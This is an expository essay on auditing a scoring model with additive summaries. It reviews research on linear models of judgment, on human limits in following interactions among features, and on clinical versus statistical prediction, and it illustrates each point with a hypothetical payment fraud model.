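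### Reproducing judgments without copying the process

A linear formula can closely predict a judge's ratings even if the judge never adds anything up. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, called a formula for someone's judgments a *paramorphic* representation, which can be accurate and still leave the underlying process undescribed. He took the term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures, so the formula alone can't distinguish them.

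His example uses two pieces of information, X and Y. If the sum X + Y predicts a judge's ratings with 95% accuracy, then so does √(X² + Y² + 2XY), because the two expressions are equal when the total is positive. Nobody can tell from the ratings which calculation the judge performs, if either. The longer expression contains the product XY, which looks like an interaction, but its output is perfectly additive. An auditor who searched a model's code for multiplications would wrongly flag this expression as an interaction.

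Hoffman fitted linear formulas to individual judges' ratings. Two of the judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then again several days later so that he could measure their consistency. After a correction for inconsistency, one judge's formula accounted for essentially all of the variance in that judge's ratings, while the other's left 17.7% unexplained.

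Hoffman also tried to build a configural formula for a psychologist he called D, who judged how sociable people were from eight personality scores. D had explained at length that some scores mattered only in pairs and that most mattered only at the extremes. Hoffman therefore used a formula with two products and a transformation that emphasized extreme scores. Its results correlated 0.88 with D's judgments, compared with 0.91 for a plain linear formula. Hoffman remarked that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he warned against generalizing from a sample of one.

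The comparison also put the configural formula at a disadvantage, because four of the eight scores entered it only through the products. The formula therefore left out any effects those scores had alone, which may have made it do worse even if D did combine scores. A fairer test would have added the products to the linear formula and checked whether predictions of new judgments improved.

A paramorph is enough for an auditor who wants only to predict a model's typical output, since any formula that predicts it will do. *On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) uses linear models of people in this "as if" sense. An auditor who wants to change the model needs more than a paramorph. The best additive summary of the payment model at 5% is 10.15 plus 27 for each feature present. According to this summary, removing "new payee" from any payment should lower its score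 by 27, but removing it from a large transfer raises the score by 30.

### Why adding works so well

An additive formula can closely fit a rule made entirely of interactions. In an experiment published in 1961, Yntema and Torgerson showed people ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and grayness. They gave each ellipse a value of *ij + jk + ik*, where *i*, *j* and *k* are its positions on the three dimensions. Every term is a product of two dimensions, yet Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that adding the three dimensions with equal weights gives a correlation of 0.97 with the true values.

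If each dimension takes the values 1 to 5 equally often and independently of the others, raising *i* by one raises the ellipse's value by *j + k*, which is anywhere from 2 to 10. The size of the effect depends heavily on the other dimensions but its direction never does, and the interaction share is only 5.3%. If one relabels the same five levels −2 to 2 and applies the same rule to the new numbers, raising *i* by one still changes the value by *j + k*, but this sum is now negative as often as it is positive, and the interaction share is 100%.

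Dawes (1972) calls a relationship *conditionally monotone* when higher values of each feature predict higher values of the outcome, whatever the other features are. For example, a student with better test scores is likely to do better in graduate school, regardless of the student's other qualities. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* describes computer simulations by Dawes and Rorer in which linear formulas closely approximated nonlinear rules of this kind. Dawes adds that if too much of a feature is as bad as too little, the feature is easy to recode so that its relationship to the outcome runs in only one direction.

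The payment model isn't conditionally monotone, since each feature raises or lowers the score depending on the other. But an auditor can't accept an additive summary just because each feature always moves the score in the same direction. Suppose a model raises an alarm only when two features are both present. Neither feature ever makes an alarm less likely, but if each is present in 5% of cases, the interaction share is 90.5%. Dawes's examples mostly use features like test scores, which spread over a wide range, and rare on/off features can behave very differently.

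Noise also favors additive formulas. Dawes points out that random error in the outcome shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change. Error in the features changes the shape of the best decision boundary. If a rule accepts only applicants who pass two cutoffs, the accepted region on a graph of the two scores has a square corner. But when the scores contain measurement error, an applicant just past both cutoffs may really have failed one, and an applicant far above one cutoff and slightly below the other may really have passed both. The best boundary is then a curve, and as the error grows it flattens toward a straight line, which is the boundary an additive formula with a cutoff produces.

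Most of this doesn't carry over to an AI model's output. Much of the reputation of additive formulas comes from predicting noisy outcomes such as grades and diagnoses, but a scoring model reads its inputs exactly and usually returns the same score each time. Suppose real fraud losses followed the payment model's scores at 5%, plus random noise with as much variance as the scores. The additive summary would correlate 0.67 with the losses and the full table would correlate 0.71, a difference that a researcher with a small sample could easily miss. The summary correlates 0.946 with the model's own scores and the table correlates 1, and everything the summary misses is part of how the model works.

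Exact weights also matter surprisingly little. For several prediction problems, Dawes and Corrigan (1974) fixed the direction of each feature's effect, then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times per problem. They compared these formulas with one that weighted every feature equally and one whose weights were fitted to the data.

| Correlation with the true outcome | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
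|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, Illinois | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat fitted ones for both groups of students because the samples were too small to estimate the weights reliably. The same insensitivity to exact weights may explain why linear models of judges often outperform the judges, as Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) found in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*.

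An additive summary can therefore predict well even when its weights are wrong. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, although the first gives more weight to Y and the second to X. A bank that told a customer "the size of the transfer counted most" could not defend that statement by showing that its summary fits well. Dawes drew the same conclusion about people in his 1972 talk, where he called linear models "lousy models of human judgment" because data fit them too easily.

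### One payment in 400

An additive summary can also fit well while getting the direction of an effect wrong. In *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) invented error-free ratings based on two test scores, one with eight levels and one with three. Raising the second score from 1 to 3 raises the rating by 10 points when the first score is at level 1, but lowers it by 4 when the first is at level 8. A linear formula still correlates 0.930 with the ratings, and a plot of predicted against actual ratings looks reasonable. But the formula gives the second score the same positive effect everywhere, which is the wrong direction when the first score is at level 7 or 8.

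The formula that fits better can be the wrong one. Birnbaum constructed ratings that are perfectly multiplicative once the scales have the right zero points, but the standard multiplicative formula, which takes logarithms of the scores as given, correlates only 0.899 with them, and the linear formula fits better. He also constructed perfectly additive ratings that the same multiplicative formula fits better (0.998) than the linear one does (0.933). An auditor can instead plot a separate line for each level of the second score. Parallel lines mean no interaction, and in the first set of ratings the lines cross.

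The additive summary is more misleading for the payment model, even though it fits better. When each feature appears in 5% of payments, the best additive summary explains 89.5% of the variance in scores, with a root mean square error of 2.85 points. But it scores a large transfer to a new payee at 64 where the model gives 10, and these payments, only 1 in 400, account for 90% of its squared error. Most of the remaining error comes from payments with one feature, which the summary scores at 37 instead of 40. Least squares slightly lowers both weights to reduce the very large error, which makes the scores for common cases slightly wrong too.

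Suppose the bank holds every payment that scores above 25. The summary and the model agree on 99.75% of decisions. In a month with a million payments, the model releases 2,500 large transfers to new payees that an auditor relying on the summary would expect the bank to hold. The auditor would probably describe the model as especially strict about these payments, when it treats them the same as an ordinary transfer to a known payee.

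A random sample of 100 payments would probably not correct this impression, since it has a 78% chance of containing no large transfer to a new payee. An auditor can instead construct such a transfer and test it with a single run of the model.

### What the summary is for

The additive summary is good enough for some jobs, such as estimating how many staff the bank needs to review held payments. It predicts that the model will hold 9.75% of payments, and the true figure is 9.5%. The difference is harmless here and would stay small if the mix of payments shifted slightly.

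An additive summary can also be a good way to start teaching people about a model. Controlling for initial performance, Karelaia and Hogarth found that people learned a judgment task better when told how the cues actually related to the criterion. They found no evidence that people benefited from learning the correct answer after each judgment, or from learning how they themselves had been weighting the cues. An additive summary provides the kind of information that helped, as long as someone also tells the learner where it fails.

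Researchers were already debating in the 1970s whether average fit is the right standard. Remus and Jenicke objected that correlation does not reflect how serious particular errors are, such as classifying a psychotic patient as neurotic. Dawes replied that most social decisions are comparative. For example, a graduate school with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants, and correlation is a good measure of whether a formula ranks people in roughly the right order.

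This answer is fair for admissions, but not for the payment summary. Suppose the bank can investigate only 1 payment in 400 and uses the summary to choose the riskiest. It will choose exactly the large transfers to new payees, which the model ranks joint lowest. A summary with a correlation of 0.946 over all payments can still get the top of the ranking completely wrong, and people often act only on the top. Hogarth and Karelaia found that even sensible rules for choosing the better of two options disagreed in 8% to 30% of the cases they examined.

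Karelaia and Hogarth note that the lens model equation implicitly treats errors in both directions as equally bad and penalizes them by their square, which may not suit decisions outside the laboratory. Releasing a fraudulent $50,000 transfer costs a bank far more than delaying an honest one, and fraudsters who discover a rare error can make it common by exploiting it repeatedly.

An auditor can accept an additive summary when the decision depends on totals or averages, the mix of cases is stable, and no single error would be serious. If the summary will be used to explain or approve individual decisions, or if someone could benefit from finding its mistakes, the auditor should look at the largest errors instead of the average error. The auditor should decide beforehand how large an error must be to change what anyone does, then test combinations of features directly, including rare ones.

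An auditor can check every pair of features for interactions with relatively few runs of the model. For 16 on/off features, 137 runs (one with no features, one with each feature alone and one with each pair) cover all four on/off combinations of every pair while the other features are absent. The same runs show whether adding one feature reverses the direction of another's effect. Repeating some of them with other features switched on at random may reveal interactions among three or more features.

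If only a few combinations exceed the limit, the auditor can keep the additive summary and list them as exceptions. For the payment model, the result is "10, plus 30 for each feature, except that both together score 10". This is exactly right for every payment and simpler than the best additive summary, which uses 10.15 and 27 instead of 10 and 30. The method stops being useful when there are too many exceptions for the auditor to remember and apply.

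## How many interacting features a person can follow

Whether an auditor can remember and apply an exception depends partly on how many features it involves. "Both together score 10" involves two features, while an exception for large transfers to new payees from familiar devices at night involves four. An auditor who forgets any of the four will get some payments wrong. Psychologists have tested how many interacting features people can consider at once and how well they learn combinations from examples.

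### Reading an interaction off a graph

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, gave 30 academics and graduate students bar graphs of made-up data on everyday topics, such as which cakes people prefer. The participants worked in psychology and computer science and had experience reading such data. They completed a description of each graph by choosing the wording that matched the bars.

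With two variables, a description might say that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. A third variable, such as whether the cakes are iced, changes the size of this difference between carrot and chocolate cakes. A fourth changes how much icing affects the difference. Participants had little chance to simplify such a problem by working on a few variables at a time, because the last statement depends on all of them.

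Each variable had two values, so adding a variable doubled the number of bars. To make sure the harder problems weren't just longer, the researchers compared a three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, which also needed eight bars and about as much text. They likewise compared four-way interactions with pairs of three-way ones.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Their confidence fell too. In *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a University of Queensland press release about the experiment, Halford recalls comments on the four-way interactions such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

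Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave a version of the task without the five-way problems to 86 college students, most of whom knew little about interactions. The students saw worked examples, practiced with feedback, and then solved two problems of each kind by choosing among four answers.

| Problem | Bars | Correct answers | Students with both right | Average time |
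|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 92% | 75 of 86 | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 84% | 65 of 86 | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 84% | 63 of 86 | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 72% | 50 of 86 | 65 seconds |

(These figures combine two groups that did different warm-up exercises, which had no significant effect on accuracy.)

Guessing would give 25%, so four-way interactions were hard for the students but far from impossible. The task was also easier than an audit in one important way, because somebody else had already found the interaction, drawn it and written most of the sentence describing it. But professional auditors may read graphs differently from students. Peebles and Ali (2015), in *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, found that the choice between bars and lines affects experts and novices differently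 even when only two variables interact.

### What the limit applies to

The 2005 experiment grew out of a theory in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998). The paper defines a task's *relational complexity* as the number of interacting variables that a person must represent at the same time in the hardest step, using the least demanding strategy available. For example, someone's choice of restaurant may depend on how much money they have. The importance of the occasion may affect the choice more when they have plenty of money, and hunger may make them extravagant unless they are really poor. Each added factor increases the number of variables they must consider together.

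The number of steps in a task doesn't affect this measure of difficulty. Counting peas in a box takes many steps, but each one is easy. Similarly, checking all 120 pairs among 16 features takes longer than checking one pair, but by this measure it is no harder.

Halford and colleagues estimated that people can process about four variables in parallel and called this a soft limit because it varies between people and studies. The four variables include the outcome, so the limit corresponds to an interaction among three features. The limit found in the 2005 experiment was one feature higher. The wording of its descriptions may explain the difference, since a phrase like "prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones" lets a reader treat one feature and the outcome as a single unit.

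In an earlier survey, Halford's group asked 30 academics and graduate students what the most complex interaction was that they could interpret unambiguously and with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. Someone planning an audit would be safer assuming that a person can follow three interacting features rather than four.

A person can still apply some rules with many more interacting features. Suppose a model checks a payment for five warning signs and scores it 40 if an odd number of them are present and 10 otherwise. If every combination of signs is equally common, this is a pure five-way interaction, because no smaller group of signs has any average effect. A person can apply the rule by counting the signs and checking whether the total is odd. Halford and colleagues use the term *segmentation* for breaking a task into small steps and doing them one after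 another. Discovering the rule from a graph with 32 bars, one for each combination, would be much harder, so an auditor who is given the rule in words may be able to follow an interaction that they could not follow from the graph alone.

### When regrouping is safe

The main objection to a fixed limit is that people regroup several variables into one familiar unit, which psychologists call *chunking*. Speed combines distance and time, but a driver who reads 60 km/h off a dial handles one number. Halford and colleagues point out that the driver temporarily loses access to the relation between distance and time. To work out what happens to speed if the same trip takes twice as long, the driver has to consider distance and time separately again.

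Chunking also makes the theory harder to test. Whenever someone handles more variables than the limit allows, its defenders can say that the person must have regrouped them. The psychologist Pascual-Leone called this a loophole. Halford and colleagues reply in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* that researchers must first establish how people do a task, and that people can't process variables one at a time when the variables interact. They also agree with another commentator, Sweller, that what people can chunk depends on their expertise. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting what a fraud investigator with 20 years' experience can follow. The invented data in the 2005 experiment gave participants few ready-made chunks, so the limit applies most directly to combinations that are new to the auditor.

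The score in the three-feature payment model depends on the payee, the size of the transfer and the device, but an auditor can safely replace the first two with a count of warning signs.

| Warning signs (new payee, large transfer) | Familiar device | New device |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One | 40 | 40 |
| Both | 10 | 70 |

This loses nothing, because the model gives the same score whichever sign is present. The auditor now has to consider two things together instead of three.

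Suppose the bank's staff already use the label "elevated risk" for any payment with at least one warning sign. On familiar devices, that label covers payments that score 40 and payments that score 10. If each sign is present in 5% of payments, the group's average score is 39.2, so an auditor who thinks in terms of "elevated risk" will see a group that scores about 40 with an occasional odd result, and will miss the interaction.

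Halford and colleagues describe a general test for whether a simplification loses information, which is to split a relation into smaller ones and see whether recombining them restores the original. Suppose John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. All three facts can be recovered from a list of who played which game and a list of where each game was played. If Mark also played soccer at the school, the lists now imply that John did too, which is not one of the facts, so two lists can no longer represent the three-way relation between person, game and place.

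An auditor can run the same test on a model by comparing its score for every combination with the score the regrouped description gives. The count of warning signs passes, but "elevated risk" fails because it gives a single score to a group of combinations that the model scores differently, some at 40 and others at 10.

### Learning a model from its decisions

An auditor without a graph or formula may learn about a model by looking through its past decisions. Laboratory studies of how people learn from cues suggest that the auditor will then form a mostly additive picture of the model.

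*Improving and Extending Models of Quantitative Judgments* (Izydorczyk, 2022) reviews two ways people might make quantitative judgments. They can weight each cue and add up the results, or remember similar cases and estimate from those. Juslin and colleagues argue that explicit reasoning is largely confined to adding, because people take in cues one after another and adjust a running estimate. People can learn non-additive rules, but with more difficulty. Their preference for adding may also come from experience, since many everyday relationships are close to additive.

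In the standard model of case memory, a person's estimate is an average of the remembered outcomes, weighted by similarity. A remembered case that matches on every feature has a weight of 1, and each mismatch multiplies the weight by some fraction, say 0.1. Suppose an auditor of the two-feature payment model remembers one payment with neither feature (score 10) and one with each feature alone (40 and 40), but has never seen a large transfer to a new payee. The estimate for such a transfer is

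(0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.01 × 10) / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01) = 38.6

Adding the effects would give 70, while the model gives 10. The estimate from memory is closer than the sum but still far off. If the auditor then sees and remembers a single large transfer to a new payee, the estimate drops to 15. An auditor relying on remembered cases can therefore learn an interaction quickly, but only from examples of that combination, which make up only 1 payment in 400 in the 5% version of the model.

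Olsson, Enqvist and Juslin (2005), in *Non-linear Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks*, compared the two ways of judging by having 30 students learn how poisonous a fictitious bug was. The bugs differed in four two-valued cues, such as leg length. For half of the students, toxicity was an additive total, 50 plus 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four cues. For the others, toxicity peaked at 60 when that total was 55 and fell off toward both ends:

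toxicity = 60 − 0.4 × (total − 55)²

In the second task, no cue has any effect when averaged over the 16 possible bugs, so the task's interaction share is 100%. The payment model has the same share when each feature is present half the time. The students judged 11 of the bugs 20 times each, with slightly noisy feedback after every judgment, and then judged all 16 without feedback.

| | Additive task | Non-additive task |
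|---|---|---|
| Students' typical error (root mean square) | 1.54 | 3.02 |
| Error from always answering with the training average | 2.75 | 3.37 |

After 220 trials, the students in the non-additive task were barely more accurate than someone who gave the same answer every time. Memory of past cases explained 49% of the variation in their average judgments, compared with 24% for adding up cues. In the additive task, both accounts fitted well. The evidence that students switched from adding to memory is weaker than these percentages suggest. A second measure, based on how students judged bugs they had not seen in training, differed between the tasks in the same direction, but not significantly. The flat learning curves also suggest that many students had learned little.

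Another problem with such experiments, according to Izydorczyk, is that researchers often fail to separate judgment from recall of cases the person has already seen, which biases their estimates of how people judge. An auditor who correctly predicts the model's output on familiar payments may likewise be remembering the answers.

### Using combinations less than they deserve

People learn some interactions from feedback. Edgell and other researchers showed this in the 1970s, using cues that predict outcomes only with some probability. Edgell later found that people give a combination of cues less weight than a single cue that is equally informative, and that this weight falls further as the task becomes more complex.

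In *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*, Edgell and three colleagues had 181 students diagnose which of two flu strains a patient had, and showed them the correct answer after each of 400 trials. The symptoms appeared as a colored shape that was either small or large. In the two simpler conditions, size determined whether one other cue (color for some students, shape for others) was 90% reliable or worthless. In a more complex condition, size determined which of those two cues was reliable and which was worthless.

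The researchers report weights for how strongly students used each cue and each combination of cues. Converting these weights back into percentages shows how often students followed a cue on the last 80 trials.

| | When the cue was reliable | When the cue was worthless |
|---|---|---|
| How often the cue was right | 90% | 50% |
| Size affects color only | 75% | 67% |
| Size affects shape only | 68% | 54% |
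| Size tells which of the two to trust | 77% | 55% |

In the color-only condition, students followed a worthless cue two times out of three. They had learned that color mattered but had only begun to learn when it mattered. An auditor who learned the payment model this way might know that new payees raise the score and wrongly apply that rule to large transfers.

The students made more use of the combinations in the complex condition, even though it had two pair interactions instead of one. Edgell and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people are familiar with rules in which one sign determines which other sign to look at. The number of interactions in a model is therefore a poor guide to how hard people will find it.

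An older experiment supports the same point about the interaction share. In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961), Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had people learn to sort eight objects into two classes of four. The objects varied in three two-valued features, such as color, shape and size. The 70 possible divisions reduce to six types if one ignores which feature plays which role.

| Type | Example of a class | Interaction share | Difficulty |
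|---|---|---|---|
| I | Black objects | 0% | Easiest |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | 100% | Second |
| III | Black if small, triangular if large | 50% | About equal |
| IV | At least two of black, triangular and large | 25% | About equal |
| V | Black objects, except that the large triangles swap classes | 75% | About equal |
| VI | An odd number of black, triangular and large | 100% | Hardest |

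Type II has the same structure as the two-feature payment model, with a third feature that doesn't matter. An additive summary explains none of the variation in Type II and 75% of it in Type IV, but people learned Type II faster. Type II requires attention to only two features and can be described in a short sentence. Its advantage is less reliable than the rest of the ordering. *Human Learning of Elemental Category Structures* (Kurtz et al., 2013) found that the advantage depends on conditions such as instructions that encourage people to look for a rule.

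An auditor could therefore find a model with a high interaction share easy to follow if the interactions involve few features and someone says what they are. A model with a lower share could be harder to follow if every feature matters in a slightly different way.

### Limits that remain with paper and a computer

The learning experiments were difficult mostly because participants worked without records. In the flu experiment, the program cleared the screen 1.5 seconds after showing each diagnosis. An auditor with a log of the model's decisions can sort it by payee and size, average each group and see the interaction without remembering anything. These experiments are good evidence about auditors who form an impression by browsing cases, but little evidence about auditors who tabulate them.

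Du and Sun kept the graph and the text on the screen until the student answered, but accuracy still fell as the order of the interaction rose. Writing down intermediate results helps more than keeping the data in view, because it lets a person deal with fewer things at once. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* gives the example of children who learn that A is greater than B and then that B is greater than C. If they can lay out blocks in order as they learn each fact, they never have to consider the two facts together.

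An auditor can do the same with the three-feature payment model by working out the pair interaction for familiar devices, writing it down, working it out for new devices and then subtracting. No step requires more than four numbers. The procedure also works for five features and 32 scores.

But someone has to know the procedure. Halford and colleagues use this puzzle from Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find it frustrating. If Sunday is day 1 and *x* is tomorrow, the puzzle becomes *x* + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which is easy to solve (*x* is 4, so tomorrow is Wednesday). Working on paper doesn't help with the hard part, which is seeing that the equation and the puzzle have the same structure.

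Economists made a related mistake for two decades, even though they had computers, training and time to check. In *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, Ai and Norton (2003) found 72 articles, published between 1980 and 2000 in 13 economics journals, with interaction terms in models that convert a score into a probability. They concluded that none of the articles had interpreted the interaction coefficient correctly.

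In a logit model, the software fits weights in log-odds: *b*₁ and *b*₂ for two features and *b*₁₂ for their product. It is tempting to read *b*₁₂ as the interaction, but the interaction in the probability *p* is

b₁₂·p(1 − p) + (b₁ + b₁₂x₂)(b₂ + b₁₂x₁)·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

for features that vary smoothly. The second part can be large when *b*₁₂ is zero, and it can outweigh the first part and reverse the sign. The size and sign also depend on *p*, and so on every other feature in the model.

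Subtraction shows the same thing for on/off features. Suppose the earlier fraud model, which adds 2 to the log-odds for each feature, also has an interaction coefficient of −0.5. The log-odds still start at −3 for most customers, but at 0 for customers with other signs of risk.

| Probability of fraud | Start at −3 | Start at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 4.7% | 50.0% |
| One feature | 26.9% | 88.1% |
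| Both features | 62.2% | 97.1% |
| Interaction coefficient | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Interaction in percentage points | +13 | −29 |

For most customers, the two features together raise the probability of fraud by more than the sum of their separate effects, but an auditor who read the −0.5 coefficient off the software's output would report that they weaken each other. Ai and Norton also point out that the significance test printed next to the coefficient does not test the interaction in the probability.

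Some of the 72 articles may still have reached correct conclusions. The coefficient correctly measures the interaction in log-odds, and the interaction in the probability may have had the same sign. Many of these interactions involved only two features, so the limit that Halford's group measured doesn't explain the mistake. The economists assumed that a number labeled as an interaction was on the scale they cared about. By 2017 the correction was well known. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, ranked Ai and Norton's article tenth among the century's most cited economics papers.

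Ai and Norton's study is the closest of these to an audit, because the readers were professionals who worked with real models and their own tools, and their articles had passed review. It is also the most worrying, because nothing warned them of their mistakes. The participants in the 2005 experiment lost confidence as the problems got harder, and an auditor who did the same would at least have a reason to slow down or ask for help. Halford warned in the press release that an overloaded worker may instead do a simplified version of the task that leaves something out, although the experiment did not test this.

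Tools can therefore store the cases and do the arithmetic, as long as the auditor has them compute the right quantity. They help less when the auditor has to explain the model to someone else. A table of all 32 scores of a five-feature model gives the exact score for any payment, but if no safe regrouping shortens the table, the auditor may still be unable to say in a sentence or two which payments the bank will hold.

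## Whether expert judgment can set the standard for the audit

An auditor who can follow an interaction still has to decide whether the model is right to use it. Suppose a fraud investigator sees that the payment model scores a large transfer to a new payee at 10, the same as an ordinary transfer to a known payee, and rejects the model because "the pattern is wrong". The investigator is relying on personal judgment about a combination of features. Researchers have compared such judgments with simple formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

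### Good observers, poor calculators

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed early comparisons between clinicians and statistical formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how such comparisons work. The question has a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. The clinician and the formula get the same information, which the clinician thinks over and the formula combines by a fixed procedure. The researcher then scores both on their average accuracy. Meehl left open-ended questions to the clinicians.

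The information can include the clinician's own impressions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 study by Wittman of 343 patients who received electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Psychiatric staff predicted how well each patient would do. Wittman's scale made the same predictions from 30 items, whose weights she set by judgment instead of fitting them to the data. Some of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale was right for about 81% of patients and the staff for about 45%.

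Einhorn (1972) found something similar in a study of pathologists, which Luchins (2012) describes in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*. The pathologists coded features of biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded predicted survival. The comparison was a little unfair, because the regression was fitted to survival times and the pathologists may never have had that feedback. Still, they had noticed the right features and couldn't combine them into an overall rating that predicted survival. An auditor may likewise notice the right features of an AI's reasoning and misjudge their combined effect.

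By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and Grove and Meehl report that the statistical method did at least as well in every one. In later meta-analyses, Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 studies of health and human behavior, and Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered 48 predictions.

| | Formula better | About equal | Clinician better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 47% | 47% | 6% |
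| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 52% | 38% | 10% |

In the larger analysis, a method counted as better only if its advantage was at least roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never had less. Their training and experience made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula. The eight studies that favored clinicians had nothing obvious in common, so an auditor can't use them to identify a field where experts are safer to rely on.

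Many of the formulas that outperformed experts were simple weighted sums, so their success is not a reason to trust the interactions in an AI model. Grove and Meehl found that formulas with interactions did better than formulas without them, but one very large study accounted for almost all of the difference. Without that study, the gain was about two percentage points in the share of correct predictions. The record counts against experts who insist on a combination of features without evidence, but it also gives little support to a model that uses one without evidence.

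### Why averages favor the formula

Recht argues that formulas win this contest almost by definition. Nothing in the record distinguishes cases that have the same recorded features, so the best average score comes from giving them all the prediction that the group's past frequencies support. Anyone who treats them differently without further information will lose accuracy. Luchins gives the example of a light that flashes red 60% of the time and green 40% of the time, at random. Someone who always guesses red is right 60% of the time. Most people try to predict each flash and guess red about 60% of the time, so they are right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

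The argument depends on the future resembling the past and on each group having enough past cases to estimate its frequencies. With many features, some groups will be nearly empty. An auditor's objection often concerns one of these groups, where the formula's advantage is smallest. The expert has also seen few such cases, but may have reasons that don't come from counting cases.

### 861 personality profiles

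Meehl believed that clinicians have some powers that are hard to duplicate, but he doubted that straight prediction was the place to use them. He made an exception for telling psychotic patients from neurotic ones, which clinicians did using profiles of scores from the separate scales of a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). According to Goldberg's 1969 paper *The Search for Configural Relationships in Personality Assessment*, Meehl predicted in 1956 that the relationship between profile and diagnosis would be highly configural, so that no additive formula should be able to tell the two groups apart.

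*Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists* (Ganzach, 1997) quotes an address in which Meehl also predicted how clinicians would compare with an additive formula. He expected the formula to beat student clinicians, who weight the scores badly and inconsistently. He thought skilled clinicians would make some of the same errors but would gain so much from reading the scores in combination that they would beat the formula.

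To test this, Meehl obtained the profiles of 861 patients, about half of them diagnosed with psychosis, from seven hospitals and clinics. He had 29 clinicians (13 staff psychologists and 16 trainees) rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

Goldberg used these ratings in 1970 to build a model of each clinician, an additive formula that predicted the clinician's ratings from the 11 scores in the profile. He fitted the formula without using the patients' real diagnoses, so it could capture only what the clinician already did. He then checked whether the clinician or the formula was closer to the real diagnoses.

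| | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Five scores added and subtracted with equal weights | 0.44 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Additive model of that average | 0.33 |
| Additive model of a clinician (mean) | 0.31 |
| Individual clinician (mean) | 0.28 |

For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the model was more accurate than the person it imitated. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the profiles and compared it with the clinician on the rest, the model was still more accurate 72% of the time. Even the best clinician did worse than the simple five-score formula, the opposite of what Meehl had predicted for experts.

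The lens model equation shows where the models' advantage came from. Subtracting the judge's accuracy from the model's gives

G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is the model's gain from applying the clinician's weights with perfect consistency. The second is its loss from dropping any valid curves or combinations that the clinician used. With Goldberg's mean figures, the gain is 0.072 and the loss is 0.046. The clinicians saw only the 11 scores, so the loss can't come from information that the formula lacked. They captured something valid that an additive formula misses, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than this raised it.

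Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings cancels out much of the inconsistency, so the model's gain falls to 0.036, while the loss rises slightly to 0.052. The group therefore did a little better than its own additive model. An auditor should take an objection to an interaction more seriously when several experts raise it independently, because a shared objection is less likely to come from one person's inconsistency, although experts with the same training can also share a mistake.

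Even when a task is configural, an additive model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the judgments themselves. Goldberg notes that in Yntema and Torgerson's ellipse experiment, one participant's judgments after training correlated 0.84 with the right answers, while an additive model of those judgments correlated 0.89 with the same answers.

### More configural, no more accurate

Goldberg's analysis doesn't show whether experience makes people better at using combinations. Ganzach separated the staff psychologists from the trainees and measured one kind of configural judgment in each, the tendency to give extra weight to whichever scores look most pathological. He added a term for the *scatter* of a profile, meaning how far its scores spread around their own average:

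rating = *a* + Σ*bᵢXᵢ* + *s* × scatter

A clinician who only adds up the scores has an *s* of zero. If *s* is positive, a patient with one alarming score and one reassuring score gets a higher rating than a patient with two middling ones.

| | Scatter coefficient *s* | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 13 staff psychologists | 0.162 | 0.285 |
| 16 trainees | 0.105 | 0.281 |

The experts relied on this combination about 50% more than the trainees did, though the two groups weighted the individual scores in almost the same way. The experts were no more accurate. Camerer and Johnson (1991) called this kind of mismatch the process-performance paradox, in which experts know more than novices and reason differently but often predict little better.

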